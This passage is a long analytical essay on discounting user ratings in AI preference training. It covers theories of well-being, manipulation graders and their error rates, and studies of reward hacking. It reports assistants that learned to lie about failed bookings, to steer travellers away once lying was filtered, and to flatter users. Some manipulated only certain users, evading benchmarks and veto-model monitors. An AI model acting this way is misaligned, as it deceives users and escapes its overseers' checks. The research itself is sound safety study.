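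The woman's case adapts an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which Tonya has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Here an assistant takes Irving's place and exaggerates how badly she would be letting down the sister who helped her move out. Tonya feels guiltier than she should, stays away, and a year later is safe and glad she did. It would have been better to help her without manipulation. Massimo Renzo adds that someone who manipulates you into reaching your own goal still doesn't treat you as free to choose whether to pursue it. Tonya is better off even if both points are right.

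A definition could rule this case out by counting influence as manipulation only when it harms the target. Barnhill's definition partly does this, but it allows exceptions such as Tonya. Under a stricter version, all manipulation would be harmful. But the developer would then have to find the harm before calling anything manipulation, so the theory would no longer help to find it.

A runner with an undiagnosed stress fracture tells an assistant that her shin hurts after a long run. She describes the pain honestly, and the assistant asks sensible questions and recommends gentle running, which would be good advice for a strained muscle. She presses thumbs-up because the answer was clear and careful. The Air Force Academy students were probably in a similar position when they gave good evaluations to professors who left them worse prepared for later courses.

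Suppose a filter deletes every manipulated rating and no others. Suppose also that, of 1,000 thumbs-ups, 100 come from people whom an assistant manipulated and harmed, 20 from people it manipulated and helped, 180 from people it harmed without manipulation, and 700 from people it helped without manipulation. The filter deletes 120 ratings. Of the 880 that remain, 180 still come from people who were harmed, so the share of misleading ratings falls from 28% to about 20%. The filter has removed just over a third of the misleading ratings, along with 20 from people who benefited.

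These numbers are invented, and the filter would work better if manipulation caused more of the harm. If the 100 and the 180 were swapped, the misleading share would fall to 12.5%. But no manipulation filter, however accurate, can remove the runner's rating.

Deleting Tonya's rating can be defended even if the answer helped her. A rating rewards a way of answering, and the guilt trip that kept Tonya from a violent man might keep someone else from making up with a decent one. Her thumbs-up is good evidence that the answer helped her but poor evidence that guilt trips help people in general. A developer might also refuse on principle to reward manipulation, whatever its results. So losing the 20 ratings matters less than keeping the 180 misleading ones.

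### Satisfaction now

The claim that Tonya was helped and the runner was harmed assumes some standard of benefit. The simplest standard is how satisfied the user is now, which is roughly what a thumbs-up records. Its best-known philosophical defence is hedonism, the view that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Hedonists find it hard to see how anything could be good for you if you don't enjoy it.

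The usual objection to hedonism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains, is Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, and you would never know they weren't real. Many people would refuse to plug in because they want to write the novel, not just feel as if they had. Hedonists can reply that this reluctance is a useful habit, since people who care about things other than pleasure tend to end up with more pleasure.

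Even a hedonist wouldn't treat a thumbs-up as proof of benefit, because hedonism counts pleasure and pain over a whole life, including the pain of losing your savings on advice you rated highly. Adding up satisfaction over time doesn't solve the problem if the assistant can change what satisfies people.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If an AI system shows him some anyway, he rates that −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later showing +100. His ratings total +100 after three showings, so a system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at the time will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Planning fewer steps ahead isn't a general solution, because the system would then ignore the delayed harms of things like clickbait.

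### Satisfaction later

Asking people for feedback later is appealing because they know more by then. The runner has had an X-ray, and the bakery owner has seen the bills. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI companies should offer at least one mode trained for long-term well-being, using signals such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, and ratings of single answers won't capture that effect.

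Anderson and colleagues accept that such follow-ups are noisy and raise privacy problems. An easier method is to score each answer for qualities psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it encourages the user to consider the other person's view, but someone would still have to show that high scores lead to better lives.

The influence can also produce the later satisfaction, which is a deeper difficulty. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The developer has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

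A follow-up survey would count this as a success. It would also count most of the cases where Claude users adopted false beliefs as successes, since those users went on believing them. For Bob, judging everything by his final opinion is even worse than adding up his satisfaction along the way, because his initial objection no longer counts at all and a single dose is enough to make the conversion look worthwhile.

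Trusting the earlier self instead doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences would encourage this thinking, even if he was going to question it later. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he hates it once he starts.

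Alice's later preference may still count even though the assistant caused it. Suppose she had been making herself miserable over every biscuit, and a good therapist had helped her relax. She would have gone through the same change, from strict to easygoing, and we would probably be pleased for her. Carroll and colleagues make this point about Bob's case, where a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Whether Alice benefited depends partly on how her opinion changed, which theories of manipulation are meant to explain. So they may be more useful for deciding which later judgements to trust than for sorting thumbs-ups directly.

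Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for people whose preferences change, and conclude that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their own cautious proposal accepts an AI system's policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would like it at least as much as the system doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making things worse for another. This protects Bob only by having the system do nothing, which in many cases is the only policy that passes.

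A developer could apply a milder version to ratings. The assistant would ask people at the start what they wanted and ask them later whether they were glad of what they got. Only ratings that fit both answers would get full weight. Alice's satisfaction would fail this test because she had asked for the opposite. Charlie's approval might pass, if the chatbot had strengthened the views he started with. The test would also give less weight to gratitude from people who changed their minds for good reasons, which is some of the most valuable feedback an honest assistant can get.

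### What people would endorse on reflection

Desire theories of well-being hold that people do well when they get what they want. Parfit illustrated a problem with the crude version by imagining a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. The drug is free and always available, so anyone who takes it will have a strong desire satisfied every day, but that hardly seems a reason to start taking it. Similarly, a companion app that made people want to come back without making them any happier would still score well on return visits.

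Defenders of desire theories therefore turn to what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. A young man raised in a monastery may choose to stay only because he has no idea what working outside as a cook or a gardener would be like. Under the informed version of the theory, he learns about the alternatives but still makes the choice himself. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI. It argues that satisfying a preference a system has induced isn't the same as the flourishing that comes with an informed commitment, which the person endorses on reflection and can still revise.

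The standard problem case is John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for her, and others think the case shows that informed people can still want the wrong things.

The bigger problem for a developer is that nobody can observe what a user would endorse after ideal reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead defines reflective endorsement as support from the preferences a person has at the end of the period. This definition can be measured, but Alice's case would also meet it.

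In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a language model leads users through a dialogue to help them work out what they value. The method plausibly assumes that people in new situations often form their preferences by reflecting, rather than already having them. But if the dialogue helps form a preference, its questions influence that preference too. "What would it mean to you to own a shop?" and "How would you pay the rent in a bad month?" both invite the bakery man to reflect, but they may well lead him to different conclusions.

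### Goods that don't depend on approval

Objective accounts hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit people for reasons other than being enjoyed or wanted. Defenders say that desire theories get the order wrong, since people want to write a great novel because they think it is worth writing, and wanting it doesn't make it worthwhile. Objective accounts explain why someone who wrongly believes that the police are following him is badly off, however grateful he is to the assistant that convinced him.

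These accounts also work when assistants can change what people want, because persuading someone to like ignorance doesn't make it good for them. But someone has to write the list, and critics usually object that this is elitist. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing. That question is uncomfortable when the company writing the list also sells the assistant.

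One reply is to add living by your own informed choices to the list. Another is that knowledge and friendship benefit only people who enjoy or want them. The second reply makes the list less élitist, but it partly brings back the problem of influence, because an assistant can affect what people enjoy.

A developer doesn't always have to choose between these standards, because they sometimes agree. The user who wrongly believes an assistant has booked a ticket is satisfied now, but has no ticket, will be annoyed later, and would withdraw the rating if informed. The standards disagree more about comfort. The man who knowingly asked for encouragement enjoyed it and would endorse it on reflection, but he might regret it in a month, and someone who judges benefit by a list of goods might say that he needed a job.

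### Who gets to decide?

That last judgement should make us uneasy. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that markets routinely reward businesses for manipulating customers into bad choices. Their examples included Cinnabon, which uses the smell of its cinnamon rolls to sell them, and funeral directors, who lay out caskets so that grieving families choose expensive ones.

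In a furious reply on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, *Cinnabon, Caskets, Catfood, and the Tyranny of Experts* (2015), Sarah Skwire accused them of "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" than themselves. They disliked the velvet-lined casket, she argued, but they weren't the ones planning the funeral, and she asked, "Who gets to decide?" She cited Maude Pember Reeves, who wrote in 1913 about poor London families that spent up to a tenth of their household budgets on funeral insurance. The families knew that they were likely to lose a child and that a pauper's funeral had no dignity, though outsiders called the spending extravagant.

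People can also choose something while knowing its faults. Econlib (2015) quotes Arnold Kling's observation that nobody mistakes an iced cinnamon roll for kale salad. If the buyer knows what the roll is and wants it, the fact that a nutritionist would have chosen differently is not enough to show that the smell manipulated them.

Some people seem to want comfort from AI in the same knowing way. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that most participants given a choice picked a sycophantic assistant over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not for the quality of its advice. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), several users described ChatGPT's validation as valuable support during psychological distress, and some credited it with saving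 their lives. The study also found that users often became dependent on agreeable answers.

Other users want someone else to decide for them. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to an assistant isn't a problem in itself, since adults sometimes willingly hand authority to others, but that it becomes one when it distorts people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They suggest that the high ratings for risky conversations with Claude may partly reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If so, many of the users who gave those conversations a thumbs-up did get what they wanted.

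Skwire's objection is strongest against a developer who infers manipulation from a choice the developer dislikes, and much weaker when facts show that the user was misled, as with the false booking. It also doesn't show that an informed choice is evidence of everything a developer wants to measure. At the end of her post, she mocks Shiller for tasting his cat's gourmet food to check whether it was as delicious as the advert promised, when he could have offered the cat two dishes. The cat's choice would have been a better test of taste, but it wouldn't have shown which food was better for the cat.

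The same goes for the man who wanted encouragement. His thumbs-up is good evidence that the assistant comforted him well, but almost no evidence about the bakery. A developer who knows he was rating comfort can trust his rating without concluding anything false from it.

### Does discounting a rating overrule anyone?

A developer can reply that discounting feedback doesn't restrict what users can do. The man got his encouragement and can ask for more. He has lost only some influence over how the company trains its next model, and the company probably never promised him any.

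The philosophy of well-being supports part of this reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being, a theory of what is good for people doesn't alone justify interfering with them. Someone could hold a demanding view of the good life and still oppose all paternalism. So a developer can doubt that comfort did the man any good, give his rating less weight, and still let him have as much comfort as he likes.

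Discounting a group's ratings can leave that group with less of what it wants, even though nothing has been banned. Take the earlier example in which the assistant can't tell the quarter of users who prefer validation by 3 points from the rest, who prefer candour by half a point. With equal weights, validation comes out ahead. If the developer halves the weight of ratings from users who prefer validation, the two tie. If the developer deletes those ratings, candour leads by half a point, and the assistant becomes more candid with everyone, including the users who wanted validation.

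Counting every rating equally isn't neutral, though, because it gives more validation to the three-quarters of users who would rather have candour. Any other weighting in a shared model would also affect people who had no say in it. One could argue for equal weighting anyway, because the users who want validation care six times as much.

A developer can't justify a particular set of weights by pointing out that some weights are unavoidable. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, make a similar argument when they say that deliberately putting healthy food at eye level can't be manipulation because a cafeteria has to put something there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it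 closes. A developer would have a good reason to discount a rating if it rested on a false belief or would impose one group's wishes on people who want something else, but disapproving of people who want comfort is a much worse reason.

The claim that discounting overrules nobody is most convincing if people can still get what they ask for. A developer could test whether "Please just encourage me tonight" works as well after the ratings are discounted as before. It might not work as well. Asking for honesty made no measurable difference in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, and asking for comfort could have just as little effect on a model trained in the opposite direction.

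Separate modes would reduce the conflict. Anderson and colleagues would leave the default assistant as it is and let people choose a well-being mode, where it could act as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it. Giving less weight to the thumbs-ups a coach receives for flattery would then be much less paternalistic, because its users had asked to be challenged.

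Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults, labels and the design of the menu would still steer people. If most people prefer the sycophantic assistant when they have a choice, the coach may also reach few of those who would gain most from it. Anderson and colleagues would also let people switch the coach off, as Alice did when she told her assistant to forget about her health and order fast food. That seems right for an adult ordering dinner, but it doesn't settle whether the developer should count her thumbs-up when the food arrives.

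## Can manipulation be recognised from a conversation record?

A developer with a good reason to discount some ratings still has to find them. People can't read millions of conversations, so in practice developers use a grader, a language model instructed to label a conversation or a single reply. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have built graders for manipulation or something close to it, and have published checks of how well the graders' labels match those given by people.

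### What the graders look for

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model. They define manipulation as influence that gets round people's ability to reason or weakens it, whether or not it succeeds. Their grader marks each reply for eight cues, which they took from a 2024 list by El-Sayed and colleagues:

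- appealing to guilt
- appealing to fear
- vilifying or scapegoating some other group
- making people doubt those around them, or institutions such as the news media
- making people doubt their own perception or memory
- making false promises
- pressing people to conform
- inventing urgency or scarcity

This list doesn't follow from any single theory. False promises and invented urgency work by causing mistakes, while guilt and conformity are mostly forms of pressure. The list is therefore closest to definitions like Rudinow's, which include both. Several cues also depend on facts outside the conversation. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so the grader has to know what smoking does to the lungs to judge that an accurate warning about it isn't manipulative.

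The Meta grader in *From Preference Data to Personalization* first gives the user's claim one of seven labels, such as valid, unsupported or invalid, with separate labels for questions on which experts disagree, matters of faith or value, and personal experiences that nobody can check. It then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader combines the two labels using fixed tables and flags a reply that failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. This resembles the mistake account with the facts as its standard. The result doesn't depend on the assistant's intentions or on whether the user was persuaded. The method can also catch a reply that never says the user is right, such as a document that quietly exaggerates the user's qualifications.

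Sharma and colleagues had Claude rate conversations, on scales from none to severe, for the risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They told Claude to rate the risk to beliefs higher when the stakes are high, when the assistant sounds certain about something it can't know, and when the user doesn't push back. Claude judges beliefs against the facts, but value judgements and actions against the user's own values. Using the user's values resembles the view that an influence is faulty by the target's standards rather than by external ones.

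A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the scales measure only the potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to that in a patient's relationship with a doctor. The doctor controls the patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness, so there is potential for distortion even if the doctor is excellent.

### How well do the labels match people's?

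On clear examples, the DeepMind grader matched the labels of academics who study influence 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged, it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time. The researchers also asked experts to label a few of the hard cases, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.15 between the experts and the grader, and −0.05 between the experts and lay people. Since 0.15 is barely above chance, the simpler reading is that nobody agreed much about these cases, though Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the grader has captured a more stable idea of manipulation than lay people have.

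The Meta grader did better on a narrower question. Three of its developers labelled 299 replies, discussed their disagreements and then finalised their labels. The grader matched the majority label on 275 replies. It flagged every reply that the majority thought inappropriate, but also 24 that the majority thought acceptable. It matched 93% of the labels when the developers were unanimous and 79% when they were split. On 99 further examples, it matched 92.9% of the labels that five experts had agreed on.

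Sharma and colleagues had one person check 50 conversations. Claude's severity ratings matched that person's in 74% of them and were within one step in 96%. A difference of one step can matter, because their analysis of user ratings counted conversations as risky only if their severity was moderate or higher, which excluded mild ones. The separate grader they used to test a reward model sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference between them.

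These graders are most reliable where people already agree, which is partly unavoidable. If philosophers can't settle whether open nagging is manipulation, a developer can't check whether the grader classified it correctly. The developer can only choose a definition and check whether the grader follows it.

Different graders can also apply different standards. Zhang and colleagues measured how training with more validation-seekers affected replies to posters who had asked for honesty. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 3.4 and 4.1 points according to two AI judges, and by 1.1 points according to a third, more lenient one. The three results agreed on the direction of the effect but not its size, so a developer trying to correct a reward by the right amount would make very different corrections depending on the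 judge.

### Do more cues mean more influence?

Counting cues would be a good way to find manipulated ratings if replies with more cues had more effect on people. Akbulut and colleagues tested this with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person gave an initial view on a policy, an investment or a food supplement. Most then discussed it with Gemini for at least five exchanges, while the rest read one-sided information cards. Everyone then gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

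The researchers gave both versions of the model the same hidden goal of persuading the person. They told the first to use manipulative cues and the second not to invent facts or deceive anyone. They counted cues only on policy questions, where the first version used at least one in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Among people who had started out on the opposite side, about 49% changed sides after talking to the first version, 46% after talking to the second, and 31% with the cards. The difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance.

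The instruction to manipulate did make a difference in some other tests. In the supplements test, 55% of people who had preferred the other product switched when the model was told to use cues, compared with 41% when it wasn't. But nobody counted the cues in those conversations, so we can't tell whether the cues caused the difference.

The results for particular cues are mixed too. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to in those where it vilified a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. This is weak evidence about the cues' effects, because the researchers tested many combinations without adjusting for the number of tests, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

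After the policy conversations, people rated the two versions almost equally helpful, at 4.24 out of 5 for the version that used manipulative cues more than three times as often and 4.25 for the other. A thumbs-up records this kind of general judgement, so a developer who deleted the ratings of every reply with a cue would be deleting many ratings that the cue probably hadn't improved. People did rate the version with more cues as somewhat less balanced, at 3.50 against 3.70, so asking a specific question revealed a difference that the general question missed.

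### What the record leaves out

Akbulut and colleagues could measure influence because they asked people for their views before and after using the model, and had a comparison group who did not use it. A developer's log contains neither kind of data. Even in the experiment, a good argument rather than manipulation might have changed someone's mind, so the researchers call this measure *persuasive* efficacy.

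The user's values are usually missing from a log as well. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, someone who cares about a local forest is short of time and asks an assistant to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If they say "thanks" and send it, the record looks the same whether the comment expresses their position perfectly or gets it badly wrong.

Nobody else can check some claims, such as "My boss yelled at me today". The Meta grader treats these as having a basis in reality unless they suggest distorted thinking, such as a belief that a large group is conspiring against the user. That is a sensible default, since most people who complain about their boss are reacting to something the boss did. But an assistant that takes the user's side after hearing only the user's account of a quarrel will often pass. The Meta researchers also say that their method doesn't extend to questions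 of advice, taste or values for which there is no reference answer. Unfortunately, there is most reason to distrust users' ratings when the advice is about personal conflicts.

Later consequences rarely appear in the same record as the rating. Someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell the assistant. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, partly to protect privacy, and think this probably made their counts of actual harm too low. The ratings they studied also applied to whole conversations, so if a grader flags the fourth reply, the user may have pressed thumbs-up because of the ninth.

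A developer can fill some of these gaps by giving the grader booking records or local rents. But that information won't show whether the man with the bakery plan wanted advice or comfort, and asking him would be easier than inferring it.

### When manipulation is rare

Suppose a developer has 100,000 rated exchanges, and 1% of the ratings resulted from manipulation. A grader that is right 95% of the time on both manipulative and innocent exchanges would flag 950 of the 1,000 manipulative ones, but also 4,950 of the 99,000 innocent ones. Only about 16% of its 5,900 flags would be correct.

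In general, if a share *p* of exchanges is manipulative, and the grader flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the innocent ones, then

share of flags that are right = p · s / (p · s + (1 − p) · f)

When *p* is small, there are so many innocent exchanges that even a grader with a low *f* raises more false flags than true ones. In this example, the grader would have to flag fewer than 1% of innocent exchanges for half its flags to be right.

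The table shows the formula's results for this grader and for one with the Meta grader's error rates on its 299 examples. The Meta grader flagged every inappropriate reply and 14.3% of the acceptable ones.

| Share of exchanges that deserve a flag | Flags that are right, grader with 5% errors of both kinds | Flags that are right, Meta grader's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 94% | 85% |
| 10% | 68% | 44% |
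| 1% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 1% |

The human majority judged that 44% of the replies in Meta's test deserved a flag, which makes the grader look good there. The share would be far lower in ordinary use. For example, Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand of the ordinary Claude conversations they sampled. The table's figures may be too pessimistic for everyday conversations, since a grader is unlikely to see misplaced agreement in a request for a pancake recipe, and a lower rate of false alarms would make its flags much more reliable.

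A first check that removes irrelevant conversations can raise the share of flags that are right. Sharma and colleagues used a smaller model to set aside conversations that were clearly irrelevant. It kept about 22% of all rated conversations and 88% of those with a moderate or severe risk. If a similar check worked as well for manipulation, 22,000 of the 100,000 exchanges would remain, 880 of them manipulative. The grader with 5% errors would then flag 836 correctly and 1,056 wrongly, so 44% of flags would be right instead of 16%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the innocent exchanges left after the first check would be those that look suspicious, and the grader is more likely to get those wrong too.

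### Which false flags do damage?

Flags that are right only 16% of the time might still be useful to a developer. Deleting all 5,900 flagged ratings leaves 50 manipulated ones among 94,100, so their share falls from 1% to about 0.05%, but it also removes 5% of the sound ratings. If the false flags are scattered evenly, they remove votes for and against each kind of answer in the same proportion, so the reward model learns the same gap from slightly less data. Losing that data matters little when ratings are plentiful. When they are scarce, deletion is worthwhile only if keeping a manipulated rating is more than about five times as bad as losing a sound one, since the developer loses 4,950 sound ratings to remove 950 manipulated ones.

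Relabelling with the same grader would correct 950 ratings but reverse 4,950 sound ones. Including the 50 wrong ratings it missed, the developer would have 5,000 wrong ratings instead of 1,000.

Even deleting flagged votes does harm if the false flags cluster on one kind of answer. Suppose people prefer a warm, accurate answer to a cool, accurate one by 60 votes to 40, which gives the warm answer a lead of 0.41 in the reward model. If the grader mistakes warmth for flattery and flags half of the votes for the warm answer, deletion leaves 30 votes against 40. The lead becomes −0.29, and training makes the assistant colder although nobody was manipulated. This can happen without lowering the grader's overall accuracy. If 9,900 of the innocent exchanges contain warm replies and the grader flags half of them and no other innocent ones, it makes the same 4,950 mistakes as before.

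Warm but honest replies are easy to mistake for sycophantic ones. ELEPHANT, a benchmark for sycophancy in social situations, includes a measure of how far a reply validates the user. Zhang and colleagues applied it to warm replies that also told the poster what they had done wrong, and it classed 73 to 92% of those from their Qwen-family models as validating. Their own judges, which looked for replies that cleared the poster of blame, wrongly flagged only 7 of 52. The ELEPHANT measure works as intended, since it is meant to detect emotional warmth. But a developer who used it to choose which ratings to delete would lose people's approval of tactful honesty, which is some of the best feedback available.

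A developer needs to know a grader's error rate separately for warm replies, blunt replies, jokes and refusals, because a low average can hide a high error rate on one type.

False flags are less of a problem when the developer wants to compare two models rather than sort individual ratings. Suppose one version of an assistant manipulates people in 1% of exchanges and another in 3%. The grader with 5% errors would flag 5.9% and 7.7% of exchanges. Both figures are far too high, but the difference of 1.8 points is close to the true 2 points because most of the errors cancel. They no longer cancel if one version is warmer and warmth affects what the grader flags.

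### Why standard benchmarks missed the problem

Developers usually compare models with benchmarks, which give each model the same prompts and score the replies. Benchmarks largely failed to detect the changes in the two main experiments with simulated users.

Zhang and colleagues found that training with validation-seekers made assistants endorse at-fault posters 6 to 25 percentage points more often. On ELEPHANT's validation measure, the trained models scored between 8 points below and 2 points above the original model. On SycophancyEval, which tests, for example, whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?", the Qwen models stayed within about 4 points of their original scores. Scores on EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, showed no relation to the share of validation-seekers in training.

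The benchmarks didn't measure how readily a model tells people that they did nothing wrong, which can increase while the model stays as warm as before and defends facts just as firmly. Zhang and colleagues detected the change because they scored the replies to at-fault posters separately. The requests for honesty also made it harder to excuse an endorsement as a response to someone who only wanted support. But separating the posters requires an outside verdict on who was at fault, which a developer's log doesn't include.

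Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language on assistants that had learned to manipulate users. The assistants often scored about the same as before training. When the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, the assistants did better on safety tests but still did most of the harm.

One likely reason is that many of these assistants had learned to behave badly only with certain people. If an assistant mistreats 2% of users, its average score on prompts from a typical mix of users can worsen by at most two percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise. If none of the prompts sound like those users, the score won't change. A tester would have to include the clue the assistant had learned to respond to, which in one of the experiments was a fondness for the colour red.

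## What happens when suspect ratings are discounted?

Suppose an assistant can answer people with weak business plans in two ways. The flattering answer gets 75 thumbs-ups and 25 thumbs-downs, and the honest answer gets 60 and 40. The developer's filter deletes a share *r* of the flattering answer's thumbs-ups. How large must *r* be before the honest answer scores higher?

Before any deletion, flattery gets 3 thumbs-ups for every thumbs-down, and honesty gets 1.5. Deleting a fraction r of flattery's thumbs-ups reduces its ratio to 3(1 − r), so honesty has the higher ratio only if r is more than one half. If 30 of the 75 people who liked the flattery were misled, even a perfect filter would delete only 40% of its thumbs-ups, and flattery would still have the higher ratio. The deletion would help a little by narrowing flattery's lead, so training would drift towards flattery more slowly.

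Real filters also delete ratings they should keep. If this one deletes a share *f* of the thumbs-ups for honesty, honesty wins when

3(1 − r) < 1.5(1 − f), or equivalently r > (1 + f)/2

If f is 20%, the honest answer has 48 thumbs-ups and 40 thumbs-downs, and r must exceed 60%. If f is 50%, r must exceed 75%.

### Training finds what the filter misses

This example treats the answers as fixed, but training changes them. Suppose an assistant's booking tool has failed. Before training, the assistant admits this 90% of the time, lies about it 5% of the time and talks the user out of the trip 5% of the time. The rewards for these answers are 0, 2 and 1, respectively. As before, each round of training multiplies an answer's probability by e^(k · r), where r is now the reward, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With k = 1, the assistant lies 99% of the time after five rounds.

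If a filter catches every lie, lying gets no more reward than admitting the failure. After five rounds the assistant hardly ever lies, but it talks users out of the trip 89% of the time. Without the filter it does so less than 1% of the time, because lying gets more reward.

Williams and colleagues found something similar in their simulations. They used GPT-4o-mini as a *veto model*, a second model that removes from the training data any conversation it judges harmful. They tried four designs. The first gave the veto model a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour, and the second gave it a written set of principles. The third scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed conversations that scored above 2. The fourth used the general instruction but relabelled harmful conversations as thumbs-downs instead of deleting them.

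Filtering often reduced harm, but no design was best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead. This behaviour is arguably harder for a developer to detect, because a traveller without a ticket will discover the lie at the airport, while one who stayed at home because of a remark about the weather may never suspect anything.

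The veto model missed much of this steering, even though the researchers showed it the failed booking and told it that hiding errors was deceptive. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the bad conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. A slightly too encouraging reply may be harmless, but if it gets a higher reward than a neutral one, training will probably make the assistant even more encouraging.

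Mixing in ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

The training method also affects which behaviour an assistant learns. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models on an equal mix of gameable and other users. Williams and colleagues had selected the best and worst conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if a user rated it highly. Eshuijs and colleagues instead compared five replies to the same message and reinforced the better ones, so if a model almost never writes harmful replies, there are few for training to reinforce.

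In the therapy setting, larger models learned less harmful behaviour than smaller ones and still earned high ratings. Safety training seems to explain the lower harm, since two models without it became much more harmful. But in the advice setting, where only users' writing style showed that they wanted validation, larger models learned more harmful behaviour than smaller ones. They no longer did so when the instructions described the assistant as a therapist. Safety training can therefore make filtering easier, but a developer can't assume it will in a new setting.

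### When no single rating is to blame

Filtering is based on the assumption that the fault lies in particular examples. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe a case where the fault apparently lay elsewhere. They asked OLMo 3, a model with public training data, factual questions that it could answer correctly, had a user disagree, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. Preference training raised this rate from 12% to 32%.

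The training data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 11 of about 260,000 comparisons involved a user correcting a fact, and the preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones did. When just one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

The sycophancy seems to have come from how OLMo's developers made the comparisons. For almost half of them, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a small model wrote the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in when a user objected, and OLMo apparently learned this tendency along with the large model's better qualities. Training on these comparisons alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered the rate to 0.6%.

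Blank and colleagues then tried deleting comparisons from the data. They measured how preference training had changed the model's internal activity, ranked the comparisons by how strongly they pushed the model in that direction, and removed the highest-ranked ones. Removing as many as 60,000 barely reduced the sycophancy. In earlier work by others, removing 30,000 examples with the same method had eliminated 63% of a different fault, so the method probably wasn't the problem. Sycophancy was spread so widely through the data that the developers could have discarded over 70% of the data at random without reducing the sycophancy.

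The experiment shows that someone could read every comparison, find nothing suspicious and still train a sycophantic model. The researchers suggest using equally sycophantic models to write the preferred and rejected answers, which doesn't require judging any individual rating. No users rated the answers in this experiment, so it doesn't show that the effects of thumbs-ups from flattered users are equally diffuse.

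Even perfect discounting would leave whatever sycophancy a model had learned before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and examples of good answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

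Both teams tested OLMo 3, with very different results. Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Their simulated users kept objecting and eventually cited sources, whereas those in the other study objected once. The harder test may have left less room for an increase, because the model already gave in most of the time before preference training. Both teams found that another model, Tülu 3, became slightly less likely to give in after preference training. How much a developer could gain by discounting ratings therefore depends on the model and the kind of sycophancy they want to reduce.

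### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

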